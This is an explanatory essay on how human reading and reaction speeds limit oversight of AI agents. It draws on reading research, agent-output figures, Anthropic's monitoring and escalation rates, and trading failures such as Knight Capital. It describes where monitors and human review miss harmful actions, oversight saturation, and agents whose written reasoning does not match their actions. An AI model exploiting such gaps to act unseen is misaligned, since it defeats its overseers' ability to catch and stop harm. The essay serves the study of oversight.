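# Human reading and reaction speed as limits on AI-assisted oversight

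## The argument and the human speeds it rests on

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people check what the system does and can correct or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the law treats as high-risk, and AI companies rely on it in their own laboratories. When AI systems mostly answered questions, a person could oversee them by reading each answer and deciding whether to use it. Oversight is more complicated for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. An agent can work for hours while its user does something else, and one user can run many agents at once.

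People, meanwhile, read, weigh evidence and decide at rates that barely change. Many researchers hope to make up the difference with assistance, meaning software, usually another AI model, that helps an overseer by summarizing, sorting, flagging or criticizing. The argument against this hope is that however good the assistance becomes, a person is still at the end of the process, and that person's speed limits how much of the AI system's work anyone has checked.

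Bandwidth is the amount of material a person can take in and judge per unit of time. Reaction time is the delay between an event and the person's response to it. Whether it is short enough depends on the intervention window, which is the time between the first sign of a harmful action and the moment after which nobody can undo it. A human in the loop must approve each action before the agent takes it. Bandwidth limits this arrangement, because the agent waits for approval and so works at the reviewer's pace. A human on the loop watches and can step in while the agent keeps working, so oversight depends on whether the person notices, understands and acts within the intervention window.

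Users of coding agents tend to move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* summarizes Anthropic's findings that experienced users of its Claude Code agent approve actions automatically more often than newcomers do, and also interrupt the agent more. In the longest-running sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic concluded that effective oversight of agents will need new monitoring infrastructure and new ways for people and AI systems to manage autonomy together.

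### The argument in premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human rates of reading, judging and reacting are nearly fixed.
2. The speed of AI systems and the number of them at work both grow.
3. All assistance ends in a human judgment. Somebody reads the summary, opens the flagged case or presses the stop button.
4. Therefore direct coverage, the share of an AI system's work that a person has read in the original, falls, however good the assistance is.

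A short formula holds the arithmetic. Let r be a reviewer's reading rate in words per hour, H the hours that all reviewers together spend reading in a day, and V the number of words that the AI systems produce in that day. Then

direct coverage = min(1, r × H / V)

The "min" caps coverage at 1, since a reviewer can't read more than the agents produce. Suppose a reviewer reads 85,000 words in a working day. If the agents produce 50,000 words, coverage is 1 and the reviewer has time to spare. If they produce 170,000 words, coverage is 0.5, and at 1.7 million it is 0.05. The last two cases feel the same to the reviewer, who spends the whole day reading in both.

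The formula has no term for assistance. A summarizer doesn't change r, because people read summaries at about the same speed as other text of equal difficulty, and it doesn't add hours to H. It changes which 85,000 words the reviewer reads that day. Strictly speaking, assistance even lowers direct coverage, because it takes time to read the summaries that the reviewer could have spent on the originals.

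That does not settle the matter, because coverage is only a means of oversight. An overseer reads in order to catch wrong actions and stop them. Assistance lifts the limit if people catch and stop more wrong actions than they would in the same hours without it. It hides the limit if the errors move into the part that nobody reads. A reviewer who reads a random 5 percent of the work will come across about 5 percent of the errors and miss some of those. A sorting program that puts suspicious items first, so that the same hours of reading catch 40 percent of the errors, has lifted the limit. But if the program recognizes only the kinds of error that were common last year, the reviewer sees a shrinking pile and fewer mistakes while new kinds of error go unread.

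The two cases can look the same to a reviewer, so the test needs deliberately planted errors. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend adding made-up failures and known bad outputs to the stream that overseers approve and counting how many they catch. For cases from real past activity, where the right answer isn't known in advance, they suggest that reviewers first work out the answers with ample time. The organization can then compare those answers with what reviewers catch under the normal load to estimate how many failures of those kinds slip through. A planted test still covers only the failures that someone thought to plant.

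The premises support a conclusion only about coverage, the share of the agents' output that people read. Low coverage means bad oversight only if the unread part contains harmful actions that assistance fails to bring to a person in time, and most of the disagreement is about this condition. The premise that all assistance ends in a human judgment also has exceptions, since some monitoring software blocks an agent's action by itself. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that people then oversee the blocking software instead, and that its records are also long. But the defender must then accept that the amount a person has to read about the software is different from the amount the agents write.

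### How fast people read

The best evidence on reading concerns ordinary prose. Marc Brysbaert, in *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. They read fiction slightly faster, at 260, because its words are shorter. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. Older adults and people reading English as a second language are slower.

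The average is lower than the 300 words a minute that textbooks long repeated. Early research supported that figure. In 1901 the psychologist Edmund Huey used a stopwatch to time twenty university students reading an interesting novel, and got 321 and 355 words a minute for their normal pace. When told to read as fast as they could while still following the story, they reached 493. Later studies that gave figures near 300 also often used short or easy passages. There is no sign in these studies that people have become faster readers in more than a century.

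Reading speed is limited partly by the eyes, which stop, take in a few letters, and then jump ahead. The psychologist Mark Seidenberg, in an estimate Brysbaert reproduces, says readers see seven or eight letters clearly at each stop and make about four stops a second. At seven letters a stop, that is 240 stops and 1,680 letters a minute, or 280 words if a word and its space take six characters. Reading speed is also limited by how fast people understand language. According to a 1969 review of listening research, comprehension of sped-up speech declines slowly until about 275 words a minute and faster beyond that. Brysbaert concludes that reading rates are in line with the maximum speed of listening, so having a machine read an agent's log aloud would not save the overseer time.

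A review of speed reading by Keith Rayner and colleagues, which Brysbaert takes as his starting point, explains why training cannot raise reading speed above 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding. People can move their eyes over a page faster if they want less from it. Ronald Carver compared reading to a gearbox, with speeds of 138 words a minute for memorizing a text, 200 for learning it well enough to pass a test, 450 for skimming for ideas and 650 for scanning for a particular word. Brysbaert finds no evidence for so many gears and distinguishes only between reading and scanning. Scanning at Carver's speed would raise r in the formula by a factor of about 2.7, which is useful if the overseer knows which word to look for.

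Checking, though, is closer to slow reading than to scanning. Some older reading tests are suggestive because they asked students to find and mark a word that spoiled each short paragraph. Students read easy texts at about 309 words a minute. With harder, college-level texts, the rate fell to 212 words a minute on one test, and on another to 154 for students tested in 1928 and 130 for students tested in 1978. These tests were designed to measure reading speed, and none used program code or command logs, so they are only a rough stand-in for oversight. They still suggest that 238 words a minute is a generous estimate for a reviewer looking for a subtle error in difficult material.

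### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024) make a more ambitious claim in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They argue that reading is one instance of a general limit, and that human behavior as a whole runs at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Twenty such questions can pick out one item among about a million (2 to the power of 20), so a person who thinks of an item within a few seconds handles about 20 bits in that time.

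Their main derivation uses a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, a figure that goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits a second. The method counts only differences that matter to the task, so it ignores how hard the typist strikes each key.

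Zheng and Meister address the objection that a typist may understand far more than slow fingers can express. They use tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a contestant inspects a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2 to the power of 65 arrangements, and a record holder inspected it for roughly 5.5 seconds, which gives 65 / 5.5, or 11.8 bits a second, for perception alone. Short-term memory may not be the bottleneck either, since memory contestants who must hold a shuffled deck of cards for five minutes still take it in at about 18 bits a second. The record for memorizing binary digits comes to about 5 bits a second. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Markus Meister says that the rates of perception, movement and language all seem to match,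 so neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck.

Other objections concern what the estimate leaves out. People feel that they see a whole scene in rich detail at a glance, but Zheng and Meister call this an illusion, since sharpness and color drop off steeply a few degrees from the center of gaze. Some critics point to information that the brain absorbs without awareness. Zheng and Meister reply that such learning amounts to little where it can be quantified. Kittens raised among vertical stripes, for example, adapt their vision to a narrower range of orientations, but the change in the statistics of what they see amounts to only about two bits. This reply is less convincing for skilled judgment, because the two-bit calculation does not cover cases like that of an experienced engineer, who may sense that a piece of code is wrong before being able to say why.

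The round number also leaves out variation that matters more for oversight than for neuroscience. Zheng and Meister's collection of measurements includes 28 to 45 bits a second for reading English, 39 for speech, and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects within half a second. They are trying to explain why behavior uses only about one part in a hundred million of what the senses deliver. A factor of four matters little next to that ratio, but it would turn a reviewer's one day of work into four. The estimate is best treated as an order of magnitude. No display, chart or voice interface is likely to let a person use hundreds of bits a second, although the figure for recognizing objects is slight evidence that a good picture may do somewhat better than text.

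The same research also gives the optimists some support. The brain selects the few bits that matter from a billion bits a second of sensation, and it can change the selection at once. Meister's example is a driver whose eyes dart between the rearview mirror, the side mirror and the speedometer, with a different 10 bits relevant at each. So a human overseer is slow at taking in material but very good at switching to the relevant part, provided that something indicates where to look. Similarly, Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that the central task in overseeing agents is allocating attention, whereas with conventional programs it was giving commands.

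### Reaction time and the cost of choosing

Reading speed matters when an overseer has to understand something, but when the meaning is already clear and the person only has to respond, the relevant limit is reaction time. In the simplest case, pressing one button when one light comes on, laboratory reaction times are around a fifth to a quarter of a second. Practice shortens this slightly. Nerve conduction and muscle movement alone take up a good part of that time.

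With several possible signals, each requiring its own response, people slow down in a regular way. The psychologists William Hick in 1952 and Ray Hyman in 1953 found that the time grows with the logarithm of the number of options, a relation that later researchers named Hick's law:

T = a + b × log₂(n)

Here n is the number of equally likely options, a is the time that does not depend on the choice, and b is the extra time per bit. Hick used n + 1 instead of n, to allow for uncertainty about whether a signal will come at all. Zheng and Meister put the rate in such experiments at about 5 bits a second, which makes b about 0.2 seconds. Each doubling of the number of options therefore adds about 0.2 seconds, whether from two to four or from eight to sixteen.

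Because reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of choices, simplifying the choice saves little time. Software that reduces sixteen possible responses to two saves about 0.6 seconds. Hyman also varied how often each signal appeared, and people responded more slowly to rare ones. This is a problem for oversight, where the harmful action is usually the rare signal.

These experiments used well-practiced responses to signals with a known meaning. A person overseeing an agent has a messier task and must notice an alert, read enough to understand it, choose and act. Reading takes most of the time. At 238 words a minute, a 60-word description of what an agent is about to do takes 15 seconds to read, many times longer than choosing between "allow" and "stop". A command that deletes a folder can finish in less than a second, and trading algorithms act faster still. So a person on the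 loop can stop an action with a short intervention window only if someone has decided beforehand that a certain signal means "stop", or if the system holds the action until the person answers.

### What the agents produce

The remaining premise is that AI work grows, and figures from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, support it. The company counts eight hours of continuous agent work as one agent-workday. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization did 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor. In June they had still contributed less than the humans. A later Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says agent work has grown elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per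 day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10 percent ran at least sixteen.

Someone still has to check the agents' work to find out which tasks failed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

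A worked example gives a sense of the volume. It rests on four assumptions:

- The agent writes 50 tokens a second and never pauses. A token is the unit in which language models produce text, often a piece of a word.
- One token corresponds to three quarters of an English word, a common rule of thumb. The agent then writes about 37 words a second.
- A reviewer reads 238 words a minute, the average for non-fiction.
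- The reviewer reads for six hours a day, without meetings or second thoughts.

In 24 hours the agent produces 37.5 words a second × 86,400 seconds = 3.24 million words. In a reading day the reviewer reads 238 words a minute × 360 minutes = 85,680 words. Reading one day of one agent's output takes about 38 reading days, so a single full-time reader reaches a direct coverage of 2.6 percent. At 130 words a minute, the pace of the hardest error-finding test, it would take 69 reading days.

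Anjaly Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports, from a September 2026 post by Anthropic, that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform. If each wrote without pause, together they would produce about 97 billion words a day, and reading it all would take 1.13 million full-time readers.

Real fleets do not behave like this, because agents wait for programs to finish and for people to answer. Output speed also varies between models, and an agent twice as fast needs twice as many readers. More importantly, most of the text is not worth reading. An agent's record contains discarded drafts, repeated file contents, searches that led nowhere and long stretches of intermediate reasoning. Many steps are harmless and easy to undo. In software, tests can show that a result is wrong without anyone following how the agent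 got there. Reid and colleagues point out that this is unusual; in law, for example, checking takes a qualified practitioner. The table shows how much difference such reductions make.

| Share of the text that a person must read | Full-time readers per agent | Full-time readers for 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 38 | 1,130,000 |
| One word in 10 | 3.8 | 113,000 |
| One word in 100 | 0.38 | 11,300 |
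| One word in 1,000 | 0.04 | 1,130 |

A large company could at least discuss the numbers in the last rows. Reaching them means ignoring 999 words in every thousand, and a person cannot choose which words are safe to ignore without reading them. A rule, such as "skip everything that changes no files", or another model has to choose instead. The harmful step may be a single command among thousands of routine ones, and an agent's written reasoning does not always match what it does. In this example, oversight therefore depends more on how well the text is selected than on how fast people read.

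At Anthropic, an automatic online monitor checks all of these agents' actions before they run, usually within a few seconds. Raj reports that Anthropic analyzed more than one billion agent decisions from August and that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Reviewing those decisions at five seconds each would have taken a person about 231,000 six-hour days. A second system checks the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human.

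Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists coverage as one of the measures by which Anthropic judges its monitoring, along with latency (the delay of a check) and the rate of escalation. Coverage in this sense counts what machines have examined, and for the online monitor it is 100 percent. Nobody has published direct coverage, which counts what people have read, for these agents. The 50 weekly cases are a lower bound on it, because the engineers who start the agents also look at some of the results. The block rate and the number of escalations describe only what the monitors noticed, so they cannot establish whether the monitoring catches nearly everything that matters, though it quite possibly does.

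### More reviewers

Small deployments can solve this problem by hiring more reviewers. H is in the numerator, so doubling the number of reviewers doubles the coverage. An organization that runs twenty agents around the clock and needs to read one word in a hundred can manage with eight people, and eight salaries are a reasonable expense if the agents control something dangerous.

It fails when V keeps growing, because holding direct coverage at a level C takes C × V / r reviewer hours a day, so an organization's reviewing staff must grow as fast as its agents' output. Under the example's assumptions, an eight-hour agent-workday in the OpenAI figures comes to 1.08 million words. At 0.5 agent-workdays per researcher, a researcher who only read for six hours could have covered 16 percent of the output. At 5.7, the same researcher covers 1.4 percent, and complete coverage would take 72 full-time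 readers for every researcher. Actual agents write less than this, but coverage still fell elevenfold unless they also wrote less per hour as their hours increased. The readers would also have to be good enough to notice a flaw in frontier research, so they would be much the same people as the researchers whose time the agents were supposed to save.

An organization can instead keep every reviewer in the loop and let the agents wait, but human review then limits how fast the whole process can run. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit when only part of a process gets faster. If human review made up 10 percent of the original working time and everything else became instantaneous, the process would run at most ten times as fast. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic sees this in its own company, where human code review has already become the new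 bottleneck. As the agents improve, the reviewers look more like the obstacle, and it becomes more tempting to let them approve work without reading it.

Reid and colleagues call the resulting failure oversight saturation. Agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can keep up with, and the load compounds with the number of agents. People usually keep reviewing, but they come to trust the automated output too much, approve by reflex after many requests, and in time may lose the skill to judge the work. Saturation can set in unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. In the formula, it corresponds to the min falling from 1 to a fraction, which can happen on an ordinary working day, with the complication that a tired reviewer also gets less out of each word.

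They propose that organizations set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk and track signs of strain, such as how long items wait for approval, how much time reviewers spend on each item and what share of planted errors they find. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system must add delay, pause its low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Only extra reviewers raise H. Pausing agents reduces V, and delay spreads the same V over more time, so both give up some of the speed that made the agents attractive. This remedy is more realistic than most because it treats the human rate as fixed and adjusts the machines to it. It also depends on someone being willing to slow the agents down before anything has visibly gone wrong.

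The formula also leaves out a weakness of hiring more reviewers. They divide the reading among themselves, and some failures cannot be seen from any one reviewer's share. When several agents work together, their planning and exchanges are spread across many records, and Reid and colleagues note that no single log captures the full chain of reasoning. A hundred people who each read one log carefully can miss what one person reading all hundred would have seen, but one person does not have time to read them all. Ten people watching the same alarm also press the button hardly any sooner than one, so hiring does little to shorten reaction time.

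## Reaction time: what automated trading shows

Reaction time is easiest to study in financial markets. For about two decades, programs there have traded faster than people can follow. Exchanges record orders to the millisecond, and the damage from a faulty program is a sum of money, so investigators can work out what each second of human delay cost.

Suppose a faulty process does damage at a steady rate until somebody stops it. Then

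loss = rate of loss × (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

The time to notice runs from the start of the damage until a person realizes that something is wrong. The time to understand is how long the person then takes to work out which process is responsible and what would stop it. The time to act runs from then until the damage ends, and includes steps such as disconnecting a server. Laboratory reaction times apply to the special case in which understanding takes no time.

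The formula also gives a more precise meaning to the intervention window, the time left to stop a harm before it becomes irreversible. A single irreversible action, such as publishing a password, has one window, and a person prevents the harm only if they notice, understand and act within it. When a process does damage continuously, the window depends on how much loss is acceptable. A firm that can afford to lose 30 million dollars and is losing 100,000 dollars a second has a window of 300 seconds. Slowing the process to half its speed extends the window to 600 seconds, which helps as much as halving the time a person takes to notice, understand and act.

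### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), which remains the standard account.

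The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders were already nervous about Greece's debt crisis when, at 2:32 p.m., the fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the staff report, as quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program's target was to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The sale took about twenty minutes, whereas the firm's previous sale of that size had taken more than five hours (Lincoln Daily News).

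High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts the sell program sold and then began to resell them. Their trading raised the volume, and because the program followed volume, it sold faster. According to a timeline in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the futures price fell about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:44. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all volume, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before because they were passing the same contracts back and forth. Since the program sold 9 percent of volume, those 27,000 contracts alone added about 2,430 to what it was due to sell over the next minute, although hardly anyone had bought them to keep.

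At 2:45:28 the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The last 6 points of the drop took 5 milliseconds, according to CME Group, which runs the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contract trades. The gap between the best price to buy and the best price to sell, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points. A safeguard in the exchange's software, called Stop Logic, then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose more than 40 points. By 2:55 the contract was back at its level before the crash. The sell program kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51.

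The halt was automatic, and the pause was too short for people to make much use of it. At an ordinary reading speed, five seconds is enough for about twenty words. CME Group says the pause was meant to let new offers to buy and sell come in. Trading programs can post offers in that time, and so can a trader who has already decided what the contract is worth, but five seconds was not long enough for someone to find out what was going on.

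The halt covered only one market, so shares kept trading elsewhere, and some of the most extreme prices came after it. The consulting company Accenture traded at 39.98 dollars at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at 39.51 dollars by 2:50, while Apple briefly traded at almost 100,000 dollars a share. According to preliminary slides from the SEC (2010), 11,510 trades took place at prices 90 to 100 percent down. The exchanges later cancelled trades made at 60 percent or more away from the price just before the crash.

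### What caused it

The staffs of the two agencies blamed the combination of a nervous market and one very large, badly designed sale. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that their findings showed "no one culprit". Nanex, a company that sells market data, disputed the role of the sale. It concluded that the sell program had mostly posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, and that most of its selling came after the price had bottomed out. Nanex instead blamed a surge of quotes and the resulting delays in the data feeds.

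In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused another suspect, the London trader Navinder Sarao, of spoofing, which means placing orders one does not intend to carry out to mislead others about supply or demand. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but that does not settle whether he caused the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested whether he did, using the exchange's records of every order at the ten best prices on each side. Sarao's alleged orders sat far from the current price, and on the sample days they studied, a surplus of orders that far away had little or no effect on later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash and find the staffs' explanation consistent with the data.

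Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 began to arrive late at about the moment the crash began, and the delay grew. When it reached 90 seconds, shortly after the five-second halt, the reporting system started to label these trades as late, as the rules required, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. The recovery may therefore have come from the halt, from traders learning that the strange prices were old, or from both. Aldrich and colleagues call the idea preliminary and tenuous, and allow that the halt may have been necessary for the recovery but not enough on its own.

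Specialists with complete records still disagreed about the cause after nearly six years, so nobody on duty at 2:45 could have worked it out before the price reached its low. Stop Logic could act without anyone knowing the cause, because someone had decided beforehand that a price about to move too far too fast was reason enough to stop trading.

### Events too short for anyone

Much smaller crashes happen far more often. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 sudden jumps in the prices of American shares between 2006 and 2011. In each, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all within 1.5 seconds. The final version appeared in *Scientific Reports* as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013).

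Johnson and colleagues argue that below about one second the market enters a different regime, in which only machines set prices. Their evidence is how the sizes of crashes and upward spikes are distributed. For events longer than a second, sizes fit a power law, in which each doubling of size makes an event rarer by the same factor, as is common for price changes over longer periods. The fit breaks down as shorter events are included, and the change is complete by about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to see that her king is in checkmate, before she moves a hand.

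Johnson and colleagues explain the change with a model of N traders who choose among simple strategies. Each strategy uses the last m price movements, recorded as ups and downs, to predict the next one, so there are 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. The ratio of strategies to traders is η = 2^(m+1) / N. If η is above 1, few traders share a strategy, and the typical price swing grows with the square root of N. If η is below 1, traders crowd into the same strategies and buy or sell together, so the swing grows with N itself. Quadrupling the number of traders then quadruples the swings, whereas it would only double them in the uncrowded market. Johnson and colleagues identify the crowded case with machines, because a program that must respond in milliseconds has to be simple and use little of the price history. In the University of Miami's press release *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology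 of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson calls such a group of programs a "cyber mob".

Most of the events have a plainer explanation. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) used the same definition to examine the 5,140 cases from four especially turbulent months, and traced most of them to an order-routing rule. American exchanges may not fill an order at a worse price than the best one showing on another exchange, but the rule protects only the best price on each exchange, not the offers behind it. A trader can therefore send small orders to every exchange with a best price while pushing a large order through all the offers on a single exchange, however bad the prices get. The trader marks these as intermarket sweep orders.

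Golub and colleagues found that 67.85 percent of the events began this way. In another 4.64 percent, the exchange's own routing had the same effect, and 27.51 percent fit neither pattern. In one of their examples, from 7 October 2008, 58 trades lowered Goldman Sachs's share price by 1.6 percent in less than 400 milliseconds. All but one of the trades carried the sweep mark, and the price recovered at once. A single hurried order could cause this without many programs being involved.

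Johnson and colleagues had argued against such explanations, reasoning that because spikes and crashes were about equally common, a rule about falling prices could not be responsible. That argument does not apply to sweep orders, which can drive a price in either direction, and the sample that Golub and colleagues used contained 2,760 spikes and 2,380 crashes. The routing explanation is also limited, because a sweep mark records how an order was routed but not why the trader sent it. Golub and colleagues suspect high-frequency traders, since ordinary investors cannot send such orders. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) identifies liquidity, the supply of standing offers to buy and sell, as the dominant factor.

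Although the claim of a separate machine regime is therefore doubtful, hardly any of the events left a person time to notice and respond, because both studies kept only events shorter than 1.5 seconds. In the minute after an event, the average gap between the best prices to buy and to sell rose from 0.24 to 0.58 percent of the share price, which makes trading more expensive for everyone, including people who had no part in the event. Golub and colleagues discuss banning sweep orders and protecting the offers further down the list, though they consider the latter impractical. Either remedy would work through rules written before the event, since no one can do anything useful during it.

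### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the American broker Knight Capital ran for about 45 minutes, long enough for people to intervene. The SEC described the episode in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, which split customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had been designed to stop sending orders when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that tracked this without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

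When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. The router sent out millions of orders and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions. Over 45 minutes (2,700 seconds), that averages roughly $170,000 a second. The figure includes any losses from getting rid of the shares later, but it is good enough for the formula.

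| Time until somebody stops the router | Loss at 170,000 dollars a second |
|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds (pressing a button at a familiar signal) | 43,000 dollars |
| 15 seconds (reading a 60-word alert) | 2.6 million dollars |
| 5 minutes | 51 million dollars |
| 45 minutes | 460 million dollars |

Senior people at Knight saw a large position building up when the market opened, but they took a long time to understand it. The position appeared in an account that collected trades from several sources, so they could not tell where it came from. The monitoring screen did not show each account's limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff then misdiagnosed the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

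Faster reflexes would have saved Knight almost nothing, but someone with the authority to disconnect the router before understanding the fault could have saved most of the money. Knight had no procedure for that. Disconnecting the router was also a serious step, because it normally handled at least 1 percent of all trading in listed American shares, and anyone who switched it off by mistake would have had to answer to many customers.

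Knight also had an earlier and much longer chance to fix the problem. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 automatic emails to a group of employees, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so a correction in those 89 minutes would have cost nothing. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not generally review them, and nobody acted on them. Ninety-seven short emails take a few minutes to read, so human speed did not cause this failure.

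A preset limit would have been faster than any of these people. Knight had set a limit of 2 million dollars on the account but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions totaled 6.65 billion dollars. If they built up evenly, they grew by about 2.5 million dollars a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have cut off the router within the first second.

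### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Automatic checks help less if a person can dismiss their warnings without reading them. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the final notices that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority published in May 2024, the trader filled in the wrong field and created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of it. For the rest, a window showed 711 warning messages, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling. The system let the trader dismiss the window without reading further, and orders worth $189 billion went to a trading program.

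If each warning was ten words long, reading all 711 would have taken half an hour, which is too long to expect a trader to spend on a routine sale. Reading only the visible ones would have taken 45 seconds. One line giving the basket's total value would have taken a second or two to read, and a figure of 444 billion dollars would have been hard to miss.

The trading program was designed to sell the shares in portions over the rest of the day. Before the trader cancelled the order, it had sold 1.4 billion dollars' worth, less than 1 percent of what it had received, but those sales still disturbed share prices in several European countries. The warnings had failed to stop the order, but because the program sold slowly, the trader had time to notice the mistake and prevent most of the sales. The regulators fined Citigroup about 62 million pounds in total. They criticised the bank for, among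 other things, having no block that would have rejected the whole basket and for real-time monitoring that passed on its alerts too slowly.

### The controls that followed

Regulators and exchanges have relied on controls that each change a different part of the formula. Pre-trade limits stop an order before it reaches the market, so the loss never starts. The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It requires brokers to have controls that prevent orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, orders outside reasonable limits on price or size, and duplicate orders. The rule already applied to Knight when the firm failed, and Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) describes as its first enforcement action under the rule.

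Setting limits in advance gives people time to think, but they can still do it badly. In 2011, Knight's compliance staff compared its controls with the new rule and concluded that they were sufficient, without considering that the order router might malfunction. That October, another of Knight's systems began a trading day using leftover test data, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticized Knight for fixing that particular fault without asking whether other systems could send out wrong orders in the same way. These were failures of judgment over months, and neither reading speed nor reaction time explains them.

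Automatic halts reduce the time needed to notice a problem and act on it to almost nothing, but people still have to understand what happened, and the length of the halt determines how much time they have to do so. After the flash crash, the SEC and the exchanges agreed on a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share that moved more than 10 percent within five minutes. That is long enough to read about 1,200 words or telephone a colleague, while the five-second halt in Chicago was too short for either. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a newer version of that short halt, which also pauses the options linked to a futures contract and keeps them paused for a few seconds after the contract reopens. This partly addresses the weakness of 2010, when trading stopped in one market but continued in related ones.

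A kill switch lets a person stop a program and cancel its outstanding orders with a single command. It shortens only the time to act, and it cannot reverse completed trades. European Union Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that use trading algorithms to have one. It also requires them to set pre-trade limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and to monitor their algorithms in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event. At Knight's rate of loss, five seconds cost 850,000 dollars. An alert at that point would have been a great improvement on 45 minutes, provided that the person who received it knew what to do. The regulation had applied for more than four years when Citigroup made its error, which suggests that such requirements reduce the risk without removing it.

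### How far the analogy holds

Agents are usually slower than trading programs. They need a second or more to write even a short command, and many of their tasks last for hours, so an overseer will rarely face anything like the half-second collapse of 6 May. Knight's 45 minutes are a closer parallel, because the staff had enough time to react and used it trying to find the cause in a confusing record. Finding the cause is likely to be harder with agents, whose records are longer and more varied than a list of share positions.

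Trading is an easy case in another way, because the quantities that matter are numbers. A firm can cap an account's holdings at 2 million dollars, and a program can check this exactly. There is no such figure for most of what a general-purpose agent does. Deleting a folder may be routine tidying in one project and destroy a year's work in another. Limits carry over best to the parts of an agent's work that can be counted, such as money spent, messages sent or files deleted. A later section covers how well they work there.

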